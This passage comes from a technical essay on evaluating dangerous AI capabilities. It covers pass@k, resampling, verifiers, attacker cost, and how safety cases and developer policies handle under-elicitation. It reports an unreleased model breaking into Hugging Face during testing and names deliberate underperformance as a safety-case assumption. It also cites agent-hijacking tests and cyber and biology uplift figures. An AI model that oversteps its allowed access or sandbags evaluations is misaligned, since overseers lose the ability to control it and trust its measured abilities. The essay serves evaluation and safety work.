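For independent attempts at one task, every p_j is the same and this becomes the usual formula. Along a chain, p_j rises if the model learns from its failures and falls if it keeps repeating a mistake. An evaluator therefore has to run whole chains and count how many have succeeded by attempt k, as Wei and colleagues did. Measuring refinement precisely takes many more attempts, because twelve refined attempts give one observation of a chain, while twelve independent attempts give twelve observations of the per-attempt success rate.

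In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that the chance of success within K attempts, with feedback after each failure, become a standard measure alongside pass@k. They tested 16 models on seven benchmarks and found that the two measures often ranked models differently. On HumanEval Pro, a set of Python problems, the best and worst models were 10.8 percentage points apart at pass@5. The gap grew to 51.7 points when the models saw details of the failed tests after each attempt. Two models with similar pass@5 scores could therefore have very different success rates when an attacker gets useful error messages.

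### When earlier failures help

The largest gain in Yen and colleagues' work came on a benchmark of specialist reasoning. Independent sampling solved at most about 14% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% within five attempts with feedback. But critic models wrote the feedback, and models fixed far more of their errors when the critics could see the grading rubric. An attacker seldom has a critic who knows what a correct answer must contain, though someone attacking software may still learn a good deal from crashes and error messages.

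A test with weaker feedback had the opposite result. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) had two models write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The checker returned an error message for each failed proof. On 11 hard problems for each model, the paper compared fresh attempts with chains in which the model saw its recent failures. The table gives the chance of success within 64 attempts.

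| Model | Fresh attempts | Failed proofs and errors shown | Errors alone shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.8% | 44.5% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.3% | 24.5% | 67.3% |

With so few problems, the 18-point gap for Qwen could be chance, but the 51-point gap for DeepSeek-Prover is too large for that. Repair had no advantage at equal numbers of tokens either. Because the history is so long, the models had to read more than 9,000 tokens for each repair attempt, compared with fewer than 150 for a fresh one.

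Copying appears to be part of the problem. In a separate experiment with one retry, DeepSeek-Prover reproduced its own failed proof in 61% of samples when the prompt included that proof, and in under 2% when the prompt included a failed proof of a different theorem. The prompt refinement in Wei and colleagues' experiment may have avoided this because the next run received only a brief note, not the failed transcript. Still, giving the Lean models only the error messages had no clear advantage over starting afresh, so removing the failed attempt does not guarantee a gain.

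### Converting an improvement into resamples

Percentage-point gains are hard to compare when they start from different baselines. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. In these tests, making 25 attempts instead of one raised average success from 57% to 80%, while newly developed attacks raised it from 11% to 81% on a different set of tasks.

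One common scale is the number of plain resamples that would produce the same improvement. If a method raises the per-attempt success rate on a task from p to p′, the equivalent number of samples m satisfies 1 − (1 − p)^m = p′, so

m = ln(1 − p′) / ln(1 − p)

Raising the success rate of a single attempt from 10% to 50% helps an attacker as much as drawing 6.6 independent samples at the 10% rate, and raising it from 1% to 50% helps as much as drawing 69 at the 1% rate. If one run of the better method uses less compute than that many plain runs, the attacker should use it.

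If p is zero, no number of resamples will match the improvement, and the formula divides by zero. An inability argument amounts to the claim that p is zero, but an evaluator who has seen 30 failures can conclude only that p is probably below 9.5%. If it is, matching a method that works half the time takes at least seven resamples, with no upper limit because p could be zero.

The formula applies to a single task and can be badly wrong for an average. For the InterCode averages, it gives about two samples for the rise from 58% to 81%, but resampling took ten because the model rarely solved the remaining tasks. For a whole benchmark, an evaluator should compare the measured curves. In the failure counts from Wei and colleagues, five refined tries left as many tasks unsolved as seven plain ones, so each refined try was worth about 1.4 plain tries but used as much compute as about 2.2.

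*ReAPO* (2026), a paper on training models to make better use of retries, reports a more favourable result. A small Qwen model attempted problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, in pairs of attempts, where the second followed a failed first. The pairs needed about 1.7 times fewer responses to match the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts. At very small budgets, independent attempts did slightly better.

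When methods differ in price, the comparison has to include cost. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, consider an attacker or anyone else with a budget of C dollars and a method that costs c per run. All C/c runs fail with probability (1 − p)^(C/c), which is lowest for the method with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

They then compared independent attempts with a tool-using agent on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, spending up to $2 on each problem. Independent attempts solved more problems than the agent at every budget, and also more than three shorter agent runs that each had a third of the money. The agent could write and test code, but it often spent its budget on inefficient algorithms or small changes to a failed idea.

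This is good evidence that more elaborate effort can gain less than plain resampling. However, Dong and Shigida used only one agent framework, and the prompt for a contest problem contains everything the model needs, whereas an agent attacking a network has to explore it. McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that whether one deep run worked better than ten shallow ones depended on the task.

### Compute-equivalent gain

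An older scale uses the compute needed to train a model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to methods that improve a model after training, such as better prompting or tools. For a model trained with compute C and then improved, the paper estimates C′, the training compute an unimproved model would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the method helped as much as training with five times the compute.

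Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate the gain from methods of that period. Most methods had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% of the original training. An attacker who could not afford to train a stronger model could still get some of the same benefit cheaply. The researchers therefore suggested that developers leave a safety buffer between measured ability and the level they consider dangerous.

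Resampling can also be measured by its compute-equivalent gain. In tests of AlphaCode, DeepMind's code-writing system, a 300-million-parameter model with a million samples per problem did better than a 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so the thousandfold increase in samples had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100. This figure excludes the compute used to generate the samples, which Davidson and colleagues treat separately. It therefore shows how much stronger a model the attacker would need without the extra samples, but not whether resampling is the way to close that gap with the least compute.

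The estimates are rough, because the researchers ran no experiments of their own and sometimes had to compare models that differed in more than training compute. A large gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on a benchmark. If no unimproved model can do a task at any size, C′ does not exist. For example, a model that cannot run code may fail a task however much training it has had. The equivalent number of samples likewise does not exist when repeated sampling never succeeds.

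### Cost per success

An evaluator can calculate Irregular's measure, cost per success, for any method that sometimes works, without comparing the method to plain resampling. If each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, then over many runs the measure approaches c/p, the average cost of retrying until one works.

This measure can favour a different method from the one Dong and Shigida recommend for a fixed budget. Suppose method A costs $1 per run and works 50% of the time, while method B costs $1.90 per run and works 90% of the time. A costs less per success, at $2.00 against $2.11. But an attacker with $3.80 can make three runs of A, with an 87.5% chance of at least one success, or two runs of B, with a 99% chance. When p, the chance of success per run, is small, the two measures rank methods almost identically.

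Recent work on security agents shows how much the scaffold can change the cost of a success. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three scaffolds on the same ten tasks, each requiring an input that crashes a real open-source program. They also tried an add-on that shows the agent how much of the program its inputs have reached. Dividing their total costs, including failed runs, by the number of successes gives the following figures.

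| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost per success with add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 of 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 | $1.10 |
| EnIGMA | 5 of 10 | $21.06 | $4.21 | $7.74 |
| Cybench agent | 5 of 10 | $49.34 | $9.87 | $2.54 |

The same model cost more than eleven times as much per success in the worst scaffold as in the best. The add-on made one scaffold much cheaper and the other two more expensive, so an evaluator who tried it in only one could easily misjudge its value. The exact figures are uncertain because each task was run only once.

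The hardest successes can also cost much more than the average. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran agents three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges. With a limit of $2.10 per run, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% at a reported $1.45 per solved challenge. With a limit of $0.80 applied to the same runs, it solved 76.1% at $1.03. The additional challenges solved under the higher limit cost about $4.60 each, more than four times the average under the lower limit. The reported totals appear to cover all three runs, while the number solved is an average for one, so a single success probably cost about a third of these amounts, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two limits.

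GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge in the researchers' main comparison, $0.42, but it solved only 9.4%. It refused in 106 of its 117 runs, and refusals cost almost nothing. In a later test, after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the model solved 87.2%. Its earlier score mostly reflected safeguards, which an inability argument is supposed to leave out.

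## When pass@k overstates an attacker's chances

Most kinds of attacker effort make pass@k an underestimate of what an attacker can do, but it can also be an overestimate, because it counts a task as solved if any one of k attempts works. To benefit from that success, an attacker has to recognise it among the failures, and the failures must not have ruined the attack. An evaluator avoids both problems by using an answer key and a fresh test environment for every run.

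### How an imperfect verifier limits resampling

Suppose an attacker samples answers, checks each one with a verifier and acts on the first that the verifier accepts. Let p be the per-attempt success rate, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt is then both right and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance that the attacker ends up acting on a right answer within k attempts:

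(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The first factor, a/s, is the verifier's precision on that task, meaning the share of accepted answers that are right. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the k answers, which approaches 1 as k grows. Because a/s doesn't depend on k, the attacker's chance of success can never exceed it, while pass@k keeps rising towards 100%.

Suppose a task has a 1% success rate and a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts the 100 right answers and about 495 wrong ones, so only about one in six accepted answers is right.

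| Attempts | Pass@k | Attacker acts on a right answer | Attacker acts on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 38% |
| 30 | 26% | 14% | 70% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 83% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 17% | 83% |

Pass@k is only slightly too high at ten attempts but almost four times too high at a hundred, and further attempts gain the attacker practically nothing. The highest chance of success the attacker can reach is also lower on harder tasks. With the same verifier and a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, only about one accepted answer in fifty is right.

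An attacker who can act more than once does better. If each answer the verifier accepts has a one-in-six chance of being right, an attacker who acts on six of them succeeds at least once 67% of the time, compared with 6% for six unchecked answers. So even a poor verifier is useful to someone who can tolerate a few failures.

### Tests with real verifiers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested repeated sampling on short Python problems from HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. They used the benchmarks' ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling.

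They also included a penalty for wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a right program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. Later attempts did more harm because the models solved the easy problems early. On the hard problems that remained, a program that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong. These models are now old, and much of the effect came from problems with especially poor tests.

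Iyengar's more recent analysis uses public data from 26 models and several kinds of verifier. Voting among a model's samples, which worked on the easy single moves of the Towers of Hanoi, did much worse on problems from MATH. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's most common answer was right for about 43% of the problems, though its samples included a right answer for 98% of them.

Iyengar also found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. HumanEval's ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. But an attacker who switches to a stronger model can't assume that the same tests will catch as large a share of its errors.

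Checking each answer a second time helps less when the two checks share errors, as real checks tend to. In the example above, a second, independent check would cut false acceptances from 5% to 0.25% and raise the limit from 17% to 80%. But when eight language models judged another model's answers to mathematics problems, at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one made almost no difference on the mathematics problems, though it raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points on a set of science questions.

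Tests that a model writes for itself can have the same weakness. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programming problems that contained a false premise, with 64 candidate programs for each. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely changed how often a wrong program was selected when a correct one was available. The extra tests probably repeated the same misunderstanding.

A verifier can also reject correct answers, which matters little to someone who can keep sampling but more to someone with a single attempt. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, discarding attempts that a language model rated as doubtful lowered the single-run success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

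### Exploits and laboratory work

In cybersecurity, the attacker often has an excellent verifier, because a successful break-in lets them read files or run commands that were previously out of reach. Wei and colleagues treat such verifiers as perfect, which makes pass@k a reasonable measure of what resampling can achieve on these tasks.

A reported flaw is harder to check than a working exploit. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI had models search its own research platform for weaknesses. Having models read the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were minor or impossible to exploit, and only experienced engineers could tell which ones mattered. This method took the least effort to start but the most human time overall. Agents that tried out attacks on a running test version of the platform gave more conclusive results, and one found a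 five-step route to other users' data for under £150. An attacker who can run the attack therefore has a much better verifier than one who can only read the model's report.

Quick checks are less common in biology and chemistry. Testing a laboratory procedure can take days or weeks, and a novice may be unable to tell a sound procedure from a plausible but wrong one. A novice with a hundred versions still has to decide which to try first.

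*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. About half could use leading chatbots as well as the internet; the rest had only the internet. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, but only 5.2% of the chatbot group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks. The chatbots often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and reagents. People who used them requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

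This is what one would expect if novices cannot pick out the good answers, though the trial did not test that explanation separately. The chatbots may still have helped. The chatbot group got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis of the combined tasks estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.7 to 2.6). The models date from mid-2025, and current ones probably make fewer such errors.

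Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger benefit on biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so a model's own score would often have overstated what these novices achieved, and its pass@k score would probably have overstated it further.

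The novices' success also shows that a verifier isn't always necessary. If a model is right 90% of the time, an attacker can use its first answer. A verifier matters most when success is rare, which is also when a large k raises the score most.

### When a failed attempt has a cost

Pass@k is calculated as if a failed attempt had no effect on later ones. Wei and colleagues point out that this is true for an attacker taking apart a program on their own computer, but not for one attacking a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords. Other defences block the network address that an attack came from. In non-resettable settings like these, they allow the attacker one attempt and measure pass@1. Prompt refinement, which gave the best result in their experiment, requires a setting where the attacker can start again.

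Many targets fall between these extremes. Suppose each failure has a probability d of ending the attack, perhaps because a defender notices it. The attacker fails and is able to continue with probability r = (1 − p)(1 − d), so the chance of success within k attempts is

p × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

The table uses a per-attempt success rate of 10%.

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Success within 10 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
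|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 100% |
| 5% | 55% | 69% |
| 20% | 34% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If each failure carries a 20% risk of ending the attack, the chance of success within ten attempts falls by roughly half, and further attempts add almost nothing. Rate limits delay the attacker without ending the attack. At one attempt a day, a hundred attempts take more than three months, and the defender may fix the flaw in that time.

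In its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, an older model, OpenAI reported pass@12 on capture-the-flag tasks but pass@1 on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on real web applications, partly because defenders may detect repeated attempts. On its cyber ranges, however, it counted a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 runs succeeded, and it noted that the ranges lacked defences that could disrupt the model.

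AISI's early cyber ranges had the same limitation. When Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the range had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off alerts. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who could reset the network after each failure would have a 97% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, but one locked out after the first failure would have only a 30% chance, and perhaps less, since a run that succeeded in the test might have set off an alert before it finished.

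The risk of detection depends on the target. During the search of its own platform, AISI found that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged repeated attempts to use other credentials. Models also seem to be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at attacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success of 100% on network attacks and exploitation in one set of challenges, but 52% on evading defences, up from 51% for the previous model. Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

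An attacker can make up for many of the lost retries by practicing before the real attempt. In one of Irregular's tests, Astra had to alter a text message on a phone without the necessary permission. It tried its method on databases it controlled before using it on the real message. Wei and colleagues describe a similar approach for whole systems, in which an attacker gathers information about the target and then builds a copy to train on.

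If the attacker can practise on a copy of the target, failures there have no consequences and pass@k applies again. The attacker's overall chance is then pass@k on the copy multiplied by the chance that the exploit also works on the real target. With a 10% success rate, 50 practice attempts and an 80% chance that the exploit carries over, a single real attempt succeeds about 80% of the time, compared with 10% without practice. A common program is easy to copy, but a company's private network is much harder, and gathering the information needed to copy it may set off alerts.

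An attacker who doesn't mind which victim they hit also gets more attempts. Twenty similar companies might each lock the attacker out after one failure, but twenty independent first attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, still give an 88% chance of breaking into at least one.

### Lucky guesses

Resampling also raises scores on questions with few possible answers, even if the model guesses at random, as the table shows.

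| Question format | One guess | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of 4 options | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Mark each of 4 statements true or false | 6.3% | 48% | 99.8% |
| Mark each of 10 statements true or false | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

Correct answers that a model reaches by guessing don't help an attacker. If a question has four options, the attacker already has the right answer among them, and a hundred guesses from a model don't help to identify it. Capture-the-flag tasks largely avoid this problem because flags are too long to guess. Biology tests are more exposed to it. For example, several of the benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' novice study ask for a single option or for all the true statements in a list.

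Evaluators can avoid the multiple-choice format. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures into open-ended ones, which it considers harder and more realistic. In their study of token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They also counted a model as able to solve a task only if it succeeded in at least two runs. That rule alone would not rule out lucky guessing on a four-option question, because five random guesses include at least two right answers 37% of the time.

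Grading errors can inflate pass@k in the same way. If a model never succeeds but the grader wrongly accepts 1% of its answers, the measured pass@100 is 63%. Stroebl and colleagues warn against using the same imperfect tests both to select answers and to judge the result, because that hides the errors.

### A novice and a funded team

For the earlier task with a 1% success rate, an evaluator would correctly report a pass@100 of 63%. Each attacker in the table draws 100 samples and can act on one of them.

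| Attacker | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Novice who cannot tell the outputs apart | 1% |
| Novice whose verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers | 17% |
| Funded team with a perfect verifier | 63% |
| The same team, using a prompt that works 5% of the time | 99% |

The reported score is far too high for either novice and much too low for the team with the better prompt, so a developer can't call it conservative or optimistic without saying which attacker it is meant to represent.

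The developer also can't assume that the errors cancel out. A novice may have a poor verifier but a better scaffold than the evaluator used, since anyone can download one. If every run failed because the evaluator's token budget was too small, pass@k is zero and can't overstate anyone's chances. A novice who allows longer runs may then have a better chance than the score suggests, even if they choose badly among the outputs.

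The difference between the two attackers also depends on the field. In software, an agent can often run its own exploit and check whether it worked, so a novice gets much of the benefit of a verifier without expertise. Claude Code, for example, solved the RAND challenges without expert prompts.

In biology, a funded team can pay for laboratory tests, but probably not for a hundred of them, so it can first use a cheap check to screen the outputs. In the example, a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones would leave about six of the 100 outputs on average. If the team can test all of those in a reliable laboratory, it succeeds the full 63% of the time. A novice with the same check but no laboratory has to pick one of the remaining outputs, and succeeds 17% of the time.

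## What a safety case can claim from a pass@k result

Suppose a model fails all 30 runs of a capture-the-flag task, and its developer wants to conclude that attackers could not use the model to break into a water company's control systems. The 30 failures are evidence about one task attempted in one way. A conclusion about attackers needs further assumptions, and more runs would support very few of them.

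### From failed runs to a claim about attackers

Each claim in the table is broader than the one above it and depends on one more assumption.

| Claim | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|
| The model failed this task 30 times | The test environment worked and the grader made no mistakes |
| It would rarely succeed if the evaluator ran the test again | The runs were independent and the model did not underperform on purpose |
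| Someone who repeats the same prompt would fail | They will make few attempts compared with the evaluator |
| Someone who rewords the prompt would fail | The evaluator found wordings at least as good as theirs |
| Someone with longer runs, other tools or saved progress would fail | The evaluator's budget, scaffold and division of the task were at least as good |
| Someone who fine-tunes the model would fail | They cannot change the weights, or the evaluator trained the model at least as well |
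| Someone who adds their own skill or a second model would fail | Neither can supply the step that the model is missing |
| All of these people would fail at the real task | The real task is at least as hard as the test |
| They could not do serious harm by another route | The developer tested the easiest route |
| All of this will still be true next year | No new method, tool or data set will change it |

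Extra runs help with the claims about repeating the test and do little for the rest.

The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues uses a notation that makes such assumptions explicit. A developer who replaces a claim about real attacks with one about test tasks, which they call substitution, must add a separate claim that the tests are representative. The template also lists "defeaters", which are specific ways a claim could be false. It still leaves some assumptions without evidence, including the assumption that low effort and deliberate underperformance are the only important causes of under-elicitation.

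The template treats every claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later work assign probabilities to the claims and combine them. If the ten assumptions in the table are independent and each is 95% likely, there is a 60% chance that all ten are true. If they are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. An attack might still fail when one assumption is false, but the 30 failed runs would no longer be a good reason to expect that.

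### Why statistical guarantees do not fill the gap

Some statistical methods, such as conformal prediction, give guarantees without assuming anything about how a model works. Suppose an evaluator makes 99 attacks on a test system and scores how far each one gets. If the next attack is exchangeable with those 99, meaning that all orderings of the 100 scores are equally likely, the evaluator can say with 99% confidence that it will get no further than the best one so far.

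For ordinary users, an evaluator can predict next week's error rate from a random sample of last week's requests, as long as the users' habits stay about the same. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a similar point about test questions in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set.

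An attacker can defeat the guarantee by making more attempts. If the attacker makes m attempts drawn from the same pool as the evaluator's n tests, each of the n + m scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the attacker has an m / (n + m) chance of getting the highest score. With 99 tests, that chance is 1% for one attempt, 50% for 99 attempts and 91% for 1,000. The evaluator can restore the guarantee by running more tests.

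More tests of the same kind don't help against someone who picks an attack because it differs from the tests. If a share e of attacks use set-ups outside the evaluator's pool, the chance that the next attack gets further than every test is at most

0.01 × (1 − e) + e

When one attack in ten is of a new kind, this limit rises from 1% to about 11%. When all of them are, it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Attackers have good reason to raise e, because they can learn from a developer's published results which methods have already failed.

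Statisticians can sometimes correct for a difference between test cases and real ones by giving more weight to the tests that resemble the real cases. They need to know how common each set-up is among attackers, and they need some tests of each one. If every test run stopped at 2.5 million tokens, they cannot use weighting to find out what happens in a run of 100 million.

A correct guarantee about the average attack could also mislead. If one attacker in a thousand has a method that always works and the others never succeed, the average success rate is 0.1%, but that one attacker can repeat the attack or pass the method on.

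Random sampling is more useful in trials with human participants. If evaluators recruit novices at random, the results extend to similar novices with the same tools and time. But Goemans and colleagues point out that study participants may still have different motivations and practical constraints from real attackers.

### How hard evaluators should try

Evaluators cannot draw a random sample of future attackers' methods, so they must search for the best method themselves. The template matches elicitation effort to the attacker's sophistication, so limited elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker. For the most sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues ask for state-of-the-art elicitation, which typically includes better prompts, tools such as a web browser, agent scaffolds and fine-tuning on suitable data. The evaluators should revise the prompts, scaffolds and training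 over several rounds on a separate development set of tasks. They should continue until they see no more spurious failures and the returns diminish, and ideally until no known approach would predictably give a large improvement.

Goemans and colleagues also say the developer should document the process and give the report and the transcripts of individual runs to independent reviewers. Evaluators can follow public leaderboards for agents to see whether other people are getting better performance from similar models, although some of those people have reasons to keep their improvements secret.

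Diminishing returns are hard to recognise when the model never succeeds. Its score stays at zero whatever the evaluators change, so further effort seems useless from the start. In the reinforcement-learning experiment by Sun and colleagues, an evaluator who stopped during the long stretch with almost no success would have missed the sudden rise that followed. Evaluators can reduce this problem by measuring partial progress, or by including development tasks that the model sometimes solves.

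Evaluators can also stop searching too early if they test one change at a time, because improvements may work best in combination, as they did in Turtayev and colleagues' scaffold.

Matching effort to the attacker creates a different risk, because a developer can reduce the required effort by assuming a weak attacker. Even a novice can download a good scaffold, so testing for any attacker with internet access should at least include whatever is publicly available and easy to use.

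Goemans and colleagues note that a stronger attacker, such as a government, might have a private database of software vulnerabilities. Better demonstrations can produce a better fine-tuned model, so the evaluators' own fine-tuning would be weaker evidence of what that government could achieve, and more effort would not fix this. They suggest a conservative threshold, set low enough that somewhat better performance in the real world would still not be dangerous.

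### What companies and the EU require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, comes close to the template's standard. OpenAI says its evaluations should "approximate the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". It uses the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". It adjusts the effort to the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights.

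In the same passage, OpenAI says it regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It says it takes this uncertainty into account in its assessments, watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed, but it doesn't say how large an allowance to make for the uncertainty.

The framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

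Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for evaluators to use 1% of compute for elicitation and for a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with more general requirements, including one to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries". It said that specific methods could become outdated and that the science of evaluation was too immature to set a precise buffer.

The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has no elicitation requirement, and the 2024 wording appears only in the list of past changes. Anthropic now promises "significant effort into investigating (for example, via capability evaluations) the case for risk", and commits to publishing its evidence in a risk report every three to six months. Its requirements may be more detailed elsewhere, since it describes its tiers for evaluating capabilities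 in a separate framework written to comply with the law. But the policy itself doesn't specify how hard Anthropic has to try to elicit an ability before it reports that a model lacks it.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists the cases in which it fell short during the policy's first year. Some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which means sampling several answers and keeping the best. Even plain resampling would have improved those tests. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and began to track such gaps systematically.

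Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accept a standard closer to OpenAI's. Under Appendix 3.2 of the safety and security chapter, they commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art, using methods such as prompt engineering, scaffolds, tools, extra computing power and fine-tuning. Their elicitation must also get at least as much out of the model as realistic attackers could.

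In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of how it meets the Code, OpenAI repeats that elicitation gives only a lower bound, but adds that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold. A lower bound cannot rule this out unless the developer also judges how far above it an attacker could get. OpenAI does describe its final decision as a holistic judgement of all the evidence.

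### Whether evaluations can give upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure is much harder to interpret because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the model's best performance.

The main example is Project Naptime's rise from 5% to 100% on Meta's buffer-overflow tests. With the new scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo reached 71% in a single attempt, so about two-thirds of the improvement required no repeated sampling.

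They also point out that a model can learn from material in its prompt. A model that has most of the skills for an attack might pick up the missing one from a manual the attacker supplies. Evaluators can test for this by supplying such material themselves, but they may not think of everything an attacker could find.

This argument is right about a model's full potential, because no number of failures can show that every possible method would fail. But an inability argument about misuse can be narrower. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that evaluators assessing misuse need to consider only the abilities that people can draw out. They accept that an evaluation could in principle assess the misuse risk of an existing model, provided the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities.

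They think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short of this, but they wrote in 2024 and didn't measure how often it happens. Later evidence is mixed. Palisade's contest showed that a single team could badly underestimate AI agents, and larger token budgets alone have turned some cyber failures into successes. But OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss was probably beyond what most attackers could do at the time. Whether evaluations fall short seems to depend on which evaluators and attackers the developer is comparing.

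The comparison is especially difficult for governments. Barnett and Thiergart note that governments' abilities are classified, so evaluators cannot know what baseline to compare a model against. A government might have little use for a model that performs below its own experts, since it could attack without the model. But that reasoning fails if the model is better than the experts or cheap enough to automate attacks on a much larger scale.

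### Adding a safety margin

A developer can include a margin in the safety case for attackers who may do somewhat better than the evaluators. If the evaluators' score is S, attackers could exceed this score by at most G, and the danger threshold is T, the argument holds as long as S + G is below T. The developer can measure S directly but has to estimate G.

In OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, an attacker would have to improve the model's best scores on three of the tasks by 14%, 50% and 67% to reach the thresholds. Whether a 14% margin is enough depends on how far better elicitation could still raise that score. In the buffer-overflow tests, better elicitation raised the score twentyfold, and requiring a margin of that size would have ruled out any model that scored above 5%.

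A sixfold buffer like Anthropic's former one also provides less margin than it seems to. Davidson and colleagues estimated that some improvements made after training raised performance as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would. If that measure is comparable to the one used for the buffer, one such improvement would use up the whole buffer. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it could not make confident predictions about the buffer with its techniques, and that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

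Developers could estimate G better from their own record. For each older model, they could compare the score they first reported with the highest score anyone later got from the same model on the same tasks. The record would contain few models, and the best-known cases are probably the most extreme. It would also be little help in predicting the effect of a new kind of elicitation. But a margin based on it would have some evidence behind it, unlike a round number chosen in advance.

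Another approach is to treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In a similar case, Constantin reports that OpenAI had paused work on Astra by August 2026 because the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further evaluations had persuaded the company that the model had reached that level. Waiting for proof would have delayed OpenAI's response.

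OpenAI recently made the opposite mistake with an unreleased model, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The company was not running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that underestimates a model may therefore also leave out the safeguards that would have limited the damage.

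Some developers rely on a different kind of margin, expecting weaker warning signs to appear before the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this is dependable for future models. The gap between the two could be smaller than expected, so that a model develops both between evaluations, or they could appear together. A developer who cites a current model's failure on easier tasks as a margin avoids part of this problem because the model isn't changing, but better elicitation could still improve performance on the easy and dangerous tasks at the same time.

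### Giving evaluators an advantage

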